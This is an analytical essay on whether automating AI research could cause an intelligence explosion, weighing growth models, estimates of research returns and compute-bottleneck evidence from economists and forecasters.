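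The dispute is about what counts as constant productivity. By one measure, productivity is constant if a fixed number of researchers keeps producing the same percentage of growth indefinitely. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark. Twenty doublings increase the number of transistors on a chip about a million-fold. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution, counted in transistors instead of percentages, has grown more than 50,000-fold.

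Percentages are the more useful measure for an intelligence explosion. Grace suggests measuring the output of self-improvement in the same way as the input to find out whether it will accelerate. For AIs that do research, this means measuring how much work each further doubling of their efficiency takes.

The count of researchers also has problems. Semiconductor companies spend money on making chips cheaper and less power-hungry, so a count that includes this work overstates how many people were trying to make them denser. And if a bigger workforce duplicates more of its own work, productivity falls even though ideas are no harder to find. Correcting for these problems could shrink the figure of 18, but the corrections would have to be very large to eliminate it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research when they say that in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors,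 past discoveries do not speed up new ones nearly enough for growth to accelerate without more researchers.

Moore's law continued despite falling productivity because the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year, just enough to offset the decline. Falling productivity therefore rules out an explosion only if research labour cannot grow much faster than that.

### Why electricity and computers took decades

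In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electricity had also been slow to raise productivity, and the economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used it. Owners first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, which saved little. Larger gains came in the 1920s, some four decades after the first power stations, when new factories had a small motor on each machine and managers could arrange the machines to suit the work.

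Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the trend. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. If so, better tools produced a good deal of feedback, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas happened to cancel it, so growth stayed at about 2 per cent.

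Jones's main explanation is that production has weak links. A firm has to complete many tasks, and a failure in one can ruin the rest, as when a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because other tasks now limit how much gets done. Computers became so cheap that their share of American business output has stayed below 5 per cent since 1985. The economics blog Conversable Economist adds that software is only about 2 per cent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would give total output a limited boost.

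These delays are good evidence that an AI breakthrough might take a long time to show up in national income. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a company that develops AI can give its own staff a new model the day it is ready, without rebuilding a factory first. Computing power grew 100-million-fold while the economy grew at 2 per cent a year, so one technology can improve much faster than the rest of the economy. In Jones's own simulations, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth eventually explodes, but it takes a long time because people have to automate the weak links one after another.

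### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has also studied growth over a much longer period than 150 years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he tries to describe estimates of world output over two million years with a handful of steady growth rates. The early estimates are based on population and assume that most people lived near subsistence. Each "mode" is a period in which output doubles at regular intervals, until a faster mode takes over.

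To join an old mode x to a new one y, Hanson uses the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where a sets how abrupt the change is. If a is large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is bigger. If a is close to zero, the two modes depend on each other and the change is very gradual. His best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which supported farming and drew on it.

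| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Growth while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About AD 2020 | At least 9.2 doublings |

In this model, the world economy will double about every six years once the slow change to industry is complete, but it currently doubles about every 15. Farming growth was about 250 times as fast as foraging growth, and industrial growth will be about 140 times as fast as farming growth. If another growth mode arrives and brings a similar jump, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson forecasts more loosely that within a century or so, the world will change within about five years to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

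Hanson tested the method by using only the data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler model, the sum of four exponential curves, came closer with a prediction of 35-fold. But its forecast of the next doubling time is much less precise, ranging from two and a half weeks to four years. The preferred model doesn't reliably predict when the next growth mode will begin, either. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1996 or 1976.

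Other people read the same history as one continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. Open Philanthropy, for example, describes an economy that has doubled faster as it has grown. Hanson fitted a curve of this kind and found that it missed the data by 10 per cent on average, against less than 2 per cent for his own model. That curve also reached infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the mathematics can settle anything with data this bad, since anyone can draw a curve through the points and call whatever is left over "error".

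Two jumps in growth, or three if the evolution of bigger brains counts, are far too few to predict the size of the next one. But they do show that a long period of steady growth is weak evidence that growth will stay steady. A farmer in 1700 who expected thousands of years of slow growth to continue would have been badly wrong about the next three hundred years.

### Fast growth without a single winner

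Hanson's reading of economic history gives no reason to doubt a fast takeoff, and his forecast is as dramatic as many accounts of an intelligence explosion. In his illustration, the new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6 per cent higher than it would have been. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years.

The record of past gains is a better argument against a local intelligence explosion. The pioneers of farming and industry never outgrew everyone else. Hanson attributed this mainly to leaks of information, helped by shared standards. In 2008 he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky would say more than 10 per cent.

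Yudkowsky instead cited the first molecule that copied itself, which took over the Earth in the sense that everything alive descends from it, and the human brain, which later gave one species control over the others. Hanson largely agreed about these cases. In both, the losers could not copy the winner, whereas AI developers hire one another's staff and read one another's papers. AI is closer to the later precedents in this respect.

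But the faster the economy grows, the further behind a given delay in copying leaves a rival. In Hanson's simpler model, the economy of the early Industrial Revolution doubled every 58 years, so a country that started 50 years late was less than one doubling behind. If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, a rival six months late would be about 11 doublings behind, and the leader's economy would be more than 2,000 times as large. For rivals to stay as close as they did then, leaks would have to speed up as much as growth. They might, since a rival's AIs could also copy faster, but the Industrial Revolution is no evidence that they would.

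### People remained the researchers

In all these cases people did the research and came up with the new ideas. Compilers spared them from writing machine instructions, and the mouse helped them edit. Eurisko is a partial exception, but Lenat still had to weed out its bad rules. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to break this pattern, because the AI would change the mind that does the improving.

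Hanson did not see why only changes to a mind should count as "recursive". He replied that many important inventions gave people control over something they previously couldn't change, and that each made it easier to improve everything else. Yet growth rates hardly ever changed. This is a good reason not to treat AI as a special case by definition. But the earlier inventions could only increase each researcher's output. The number of researchers depended on births, schooling and budgets, and grew slowly.

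The chip industry took about four decades to expand its research workforce 18-fold. A developer whose researchers are AIs could run 18 times as many on its existing chips after a little over four doublings of efficiency. If the computing power needed to run a model fell as fast as the computing power needed to train one has fallen, by a factor of two to six a year, this would take from about 19 months to about four years. In the chip industry, though, an 18-fold increase was only enough to keep progress at its old rate.

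## How strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate

A developer whose AIs do the research can expand its workforce much faster than the chip industry did. That speeds up progress only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. In 2010 Chalmers used general reasoning about intelligence to try to show that the feedback would be strong enough. Economists have since written the condition as an equation, and several groups have tried to estimate the numbers in it.

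### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people build an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, that AI can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such steps, the latest AI would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

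Chalmers's evidence was that small differences between people can have large effects. He thought Alan Turing was only somewhat better at designing things than an average person, yet Turing helped invent the computer. Chalmers suspected that the thesis was, if anything, too cautious.

But the thesis doesn't imply that progress accelerates. If each step takes six months, the hundredfold gain takes almost 25 years, and the AI improves by the same percentage every year. Progress speeds up only if the steps get larger or take less time. Chalmers treated shorter steps as a separate process, a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones.

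The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of the research can hold up the rest, and that hardware will run into physical limits. He also objects that evidence from a narrow range can't support a claim about sustained growth. Even if proportionality holds between an average person and Turing, it might fail long before an AI is a hundred times as intelligent as either. This is a serious gap in Chalmers's argument, because nobody has experience of minds beyond the human range.

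Thorstad adds that performance has often grown much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for example, have needed many times more computing power for each fixed gain in their Elo rating. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, a computer scientist found it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. If so, Good was not justified in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

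The chess example depends on how strength is measured, however. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale but about tenfold a decade on the more basic measure. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Chalmers faces the same difficulty, because "10 per cent more intelligent" has no definite meaning without a scale.

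### The growth equation

Recent models mostly avoid the problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which has natural units. If a developer needs half as much compute to get the same AI ability, efficiency has doubled. Many of these models adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in the whole economy. With A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour, it is

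increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them repeat one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, as they have in the chip industry. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

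growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, the growth rate of efficiency falls to 71 per cent of what it was each time efficiency doubles. A growing team can keep the rate constant if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour. This ratio is r, the returns to software research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2, so efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research labour.

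Now suppose AI does all the research. A developer devotes an amount of compute C to running AI researchers, and each copy needs less compute as efficiency rises. The research workforce is then

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

increase in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

A rise in efficiency now has two opposing effects. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and compute is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which multiplies the rate by 0.71. The net effect is a factor of 1.07, so progress speeds up. In general, progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r, the ratio of λ to β, being greater than 1. This ratio works much like the reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

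Ord defines r differently, as the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 as defined here and 1.3 as Ord defines it.

The step L = C × A assumes that models become more efficient to run as they become more efficient to train, and that AIs doing research need compute only to think. They also need compute for experiments, and a shortage of compute for those experiments could weaken the feedback.

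### Three worked cases

The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and compute never grows.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93 per cent | 3.7 years | About 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 81 per cent | 2.3 years | About 2.7 years |
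| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 123 per cent | 15 years | Never |

The figure of 7.5 years comes from adding up an endless series of shrinking doublings:

0.5 + 0.467 + 0.435 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 7.5 years

In practice, efficiency would hit some limit before then, so the time needed for a thousandfold gain is more informative. At a constant six months per doubling, that gain would take five years. An r of 1.2 shortens this to 3.7 years, and an r of 0.5 lengthens it to 15.

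Acceleration would be hard to detect early on. After two years, efficiency has risen about 23-fold if r is 1.2, compared with 16-fold under steady growth. Developers can measure algorithmic efficiency only roughly, so one could be on an accelerating path for two years without being sure of it.

The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 98.6 per cent as long as the last, and the equation takes 36 years to reach infinity.

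A low r doesn't rule out a burst of rapid progress, either, because automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce before the feedback begins. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every six months, and AI then increases research labour 100-fold overnight, with a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.6. Progress immediately becomes four times as fast, and the next doubling takes about seven weeks. Each later doubling takes 23 per cent longer, and after about 22 months progress is back to its old pace. By then efficiency has risen 100-fold, compared with about 12-fold without the extra labour.

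### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but if efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. The difficulty is deciding what to count as efficiency and what to count as research labour.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For language models, they used Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of a given quality had fallen faster, halving about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between these two rates, estimating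 that efficiency doubled about every six months for both training and running.

Training efficiency grew at very different rates in other areas of AI. It doubled about every 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota, where the data covered only a short period. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models because these models are the most likely basis for automated researchers.

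They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1. They also thought their efficiency figures left out a good deal of progress. On particular kinds of task, fine-tuning, better prompts and tools around a finished model often helped as much as using more than five times the training compute, and wholly new abilities are hard to express as gains in efficiency.

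Whether r is above 1 depends heavily on how quickly efficiency doubles. If it doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, so r is above 1 only if research labour grows more slowly than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, which would put r between about 1.3 and 2. With an eight-month doubling time, r falls to between 0.95 and 1.5. At 14 months, the slow end of Epoch AI's interval, even the higher value is 0.86.

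Company headcount may also be the wrong measure of research labour, because universities and rival companies contributed many of the efficiency gains, and some of a company's staff sell software or run the offices. The number of people doing useful AI research might have grown faster or slower than headcount.

Experts still disagree about whether the software feedback would be explosive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

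*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of several feedback loops running at once. For instance, better AI can raise a company's revenue, which can pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues use a version in which the strengths of the loops add together. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fall short of the threshold of 1 on its own, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1. The economic loops are slower because earning the money and building data centres takes time.

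Davidson had already built a model of takeoff in 2023. According to a summary in *The AI explosion might never happen*, he used it to forecast the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median forecast was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent chance that it would take between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort more broadly. They count experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as well as people, and weight each input by its share of spending. As best they can tell, efficiency, staff and chips all roughly tripled each year, so their estimate of the return to research is

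ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

which is exactly on the borderline. They don't have the actual spending shares, and estimates of efficiency growth vary a lot. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the first stage of training at the largest scale, the return would be about 0.8. If it grew tenfold, Epoch AI's 2026 figure for all stages of development, the return would be 2.1. Research effort may also have grown faster recently than these figures allow. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months, which would lower the return unless discoveries sped up to match.

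### The threshold for partly automated research

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only once AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a better model adds less to total research effort, and the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency

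Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and estimate that doubling efficiency raises this score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep the pace from falling, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

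For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual productivity gain per point from Anthropic's experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. The feedback would therefore have to be a little less than twice as strong to reach the threshold.

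This figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain. They also note that making people faster speeds up research by a smaller proportion, because labour is only one input. But averaging over 16 points hides any recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. In their note for METR, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

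### Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion with the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but doesn't expect a sudden leap to superintelligence soon.

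In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1, so Naam's conclusion puts the present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. If Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other two quantities hold, each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The 16 points gained since early 2025 would then have multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6, far less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

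A gain that small is quite plausible. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI makes researchers four times as productive but leaves the other inputs unchanged, total research effort rises by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6-fold. The loop then needs to be about five times stronger. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. If research effort rose by that much, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

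Changing a different input reverses the conclusion. If the gain in research effort is still fourfold but algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the strength of the loop is about 1.2, and AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. Inputs that researchers have seriously proposed can put the loop anywhere from about a seventh of the required strength to slightly above it. Naam's range is a reasonable reading of the data, but a much smaller gap is also reasonable.

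*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the rest of Naam's case. Naam argues that AI still completes only short pieces of research by itself, that each gain in its ability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and that faster progress takes exponentially more money and compute. Smith, an economics blogger who published Naam's article as a guest post, is agnostic because he thinks the case rests on a lot of assumptions.

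The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are closer to Naam's view. Smith reports that they found AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it cost more in research spending, and that they concluded from a model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because it means only that β is above zero, and progress can still accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ.

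Patel replies that the loop could strengthen suddenly. In an essay that Smith quotes, he compares AI research with mathematics and competitive programming. AIs could practise both thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and within a few years they went from worse than most people to better than the best. He expects the same in AI research because its results are also checkable. If he is right, an average over the past two years is a poor guide to the next two. If the loop's strength doubled every year, it would close a fivefold to tenfold gap in two to three and a half years. Nobody has measured how fast the strength is changing. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

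### Efficiency and intelligence

The growth equation describes a rising number of copies of the same researcher, with no increase in their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the process an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. The equation may understate what would happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But adding intelligence to the equation brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

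Developers can turn some efficiency gains into greater intelligence by spending the compute they save on a bigger model. Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2 but could write working code and translate between languages. But Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods master tasks where no program can score the results.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility in one of their models, which separates narrow abilities from broad ones. An AI needs only the narrow ability to improve algorithms to keep the feedback going, but its effect on the economy depends on much broader abilities. Efficiency gains could then accelerate for years while AI became useful at other work no faster than before. They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, though a narrow system might discover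 something that quickly improved broad abilities too, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

Narrow gains can also run out. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which the feedback passes the threshold for a while and then drops below it.

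Some measures can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 90 per cent of tasks right makes one mistake in ten, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right makes one in a thousand. At 100 per cent, the time between mistakes is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. It could still be bad at learning new ones. Ord thinks this applies to METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, so a sudden rise in it would not prove that AI had overtaken people in general.

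### Why generation time matters

In the growth equation, efficiency rises smoothly, as if every discovery sped up research immediately. Real feedback comes in rounds, because the AI doing the research stays the same for a whole generation time, until the developer finishes a better one. Ord shows that including this delay changes what is possible.

If every round takes three months, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency on that date is finite, no matter how large the gains are. Efficiency can reach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity, only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Improvement must also continue without an upper bound, but the gains don't have to grow; adding the same amount each round would be enough.

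The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AIs do the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. For a finite total like this, the doublings must shorten fast enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote.

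With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, efficiency in the smooth equation reaches infinity after about 2.7 years. If the AI researchers instead improve only once every three months, and efficiency rises in a straight line in between, it reaches about 135 times its starting value after two years and nine months and passes 1,000 times within three and a half years. In this case, generation time keeps efficiency finite and delays the acceleration, but doesn't prevent it.

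Eth and Davidson considered the months needed to train each new model a possible obstacle, but argued that better algorithms also speed up training runs and experiments, so rounds of improvement could keep getting shorter. Ord accepts that the rounds could become much shorter but thinks they would reach a minimum length. If each round then improved AI by a constant proportion, progress would continue exponentially at a much higher rate than before, until it neared some limit on intelligence or efficiency.

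Ord doesn't find this reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year. He also warns that rising growth rates don't show that progress will become infinite at some finite date. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, the curve would keep getting steeper but never become vertical.

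Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These times depend on what is being improved. A new way of manufacturing chips can take decades and a better training method months, while an AI can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds. The fastest loop is also the most limited, because an AI that keeps redesigning its tools without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of useful changes.

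## Whether experiments and computing power hold research back

The growth equation for a fully automated developer leaves out the compute that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and sets aside 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 per researcher. It then builds an AI as good as its researchers and runs a million copies, but still has only 100,000 chips for experiments. Each copy gets a tenth of a chip, so a test that used to take one day now takes a thousand, and most copies spend most of their time waiting.

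Copies of an AI researcher need chips too, and a chip running one cannot run an experiment at the same time. AI developers accept that compute can limit progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which compute is the only limit on the pace of progress.

A shortage of experiments would hold research back less if extra thinking could make up for it. A million researchers who could run only a few experiments might plan them far better than a thousand researchers would.

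### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on researchers and $100 million on compute for experiments, and then the price of compute halves while salaries stay the same. To get the most research for its money, the developer would multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ.

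If σ is 2, the ratio rises fourfold. The developer then spends twice as much on compute as on researchers, even though compute is half the price, because compute can do much of what the researchers did. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises only 1.4-fold, and the developer spends 71 cents on compute for every dollar it spends on researchers, because more compute is of little use without more people. If σ is exactly 1, spending stays evenly split. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

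The usual formula for research output from compute K and labour L is

output = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table gives both inputs equal weight, keeps compute fixed and multiplies labour.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
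|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | About 250,000 | None |

With a fixed stock of chips and a σ of 0.5, going from 1 researcher to 100 doesn't quite double output, and going from 100 to a million adds almost nothing. With a σ of 2, the fixed stock of chips hardly matters.

The elasticity also changes how strong the software feedback has to be. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions for lasting acceleration when AI can do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as r, the returns to software research, is above 1, as before. If σ is 1, r counts only in proportion to labour's weight, so it has to be above 2 when labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, lasting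 acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Even if σ is below 1, research output could still rise sharply before a shortage of chips stopped the growth. At a σ of 0.8, it could rise as much as 16-fold.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. For each observation, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

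Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as the developer with a σ of 2 does in the example above.

The other version of the calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, which kept growing. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper per calculation while the largest model comes to need a thousand times as many calculations. A test at a fixed fraction of that model's size then costs 100 times as much. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they have no good substitute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative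 value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The baseline uses better data, but allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly.

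The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate. The number of large experiments a company can run is supposed to be one of the equation's two inputs. It is calculated as research compute divided by training compute, so it never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits 98 per cent of the variation. The estimate of −0.10 is therefore much weaker evidence than its small margin of error suggests.

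The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With only the data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold above which a software-only explosion is plausible. DeepMind's figures alone, which include the best wage data, give 2.30.

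Some of the inputs are also rough. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. The same method would give an estimate of about $30 million for OpenAI's research compute, but the company spent about $1 billion on it in 2024. Such errors would affect σ only if their proportion changed from year to year.

Better records would still only cover companies whose mix of people and chips changed gradually. The dispute is about what happens when labour grows a hundredfold or more and chips do not, and σ may be different in that case. Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally good, though a much cleverer researcher might save experiments in a way that a thousand ordinary ones could not. They plan to run randomised trials, which would avoid some of these problems.

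### Getting more from the same chips

People who doubt the compute objection usually reply that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, a team can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this saving in their model and find that a constant saving does not change the conditions for an explosion. It gives a developer more experiments once, and then the same shortage returns. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating from ever smaller tests.

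Small tests can also mislead, as they would have done with the transformer, whose advantage is modest in tiny models.

Researchers can also choose their experiments better. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes, of which 20 helped. With perfect foresight, it would have tried only those 20 and used 97 per cent less compute. AI researchers with more time to think could achieve part of that saving by checking one another's plans, looking for bugs before a run starts and stopping runs that are going badly. But even perfect foresight would have cut the agent's compute only about 35-fold, and nobody could have such foresight without first seeing the results of many experiments.

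The strongest reply is that better algorithms also let experiments run on less computing power, as Forethought points out they have in the past. If each doubling of efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, the ratio between the two never changes, so it doesn't matter how well one can replace the other. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

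This works only if the experiments stay the same size relative to what the chips can do. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu assume that they don't, because developers use better algorithms to train better models, and tests of new ideas have to grow with those models. A developer could avoid that by holding its best model at a fixed level of ability and making it cheaper to train and run. Its AI workforce would then grow quickly without becoming more intelligent, and the developer could later use that workforce to build something better. Training and running a model may not get cheaper at the same rate. If σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly will eventually limit the rate of progress.

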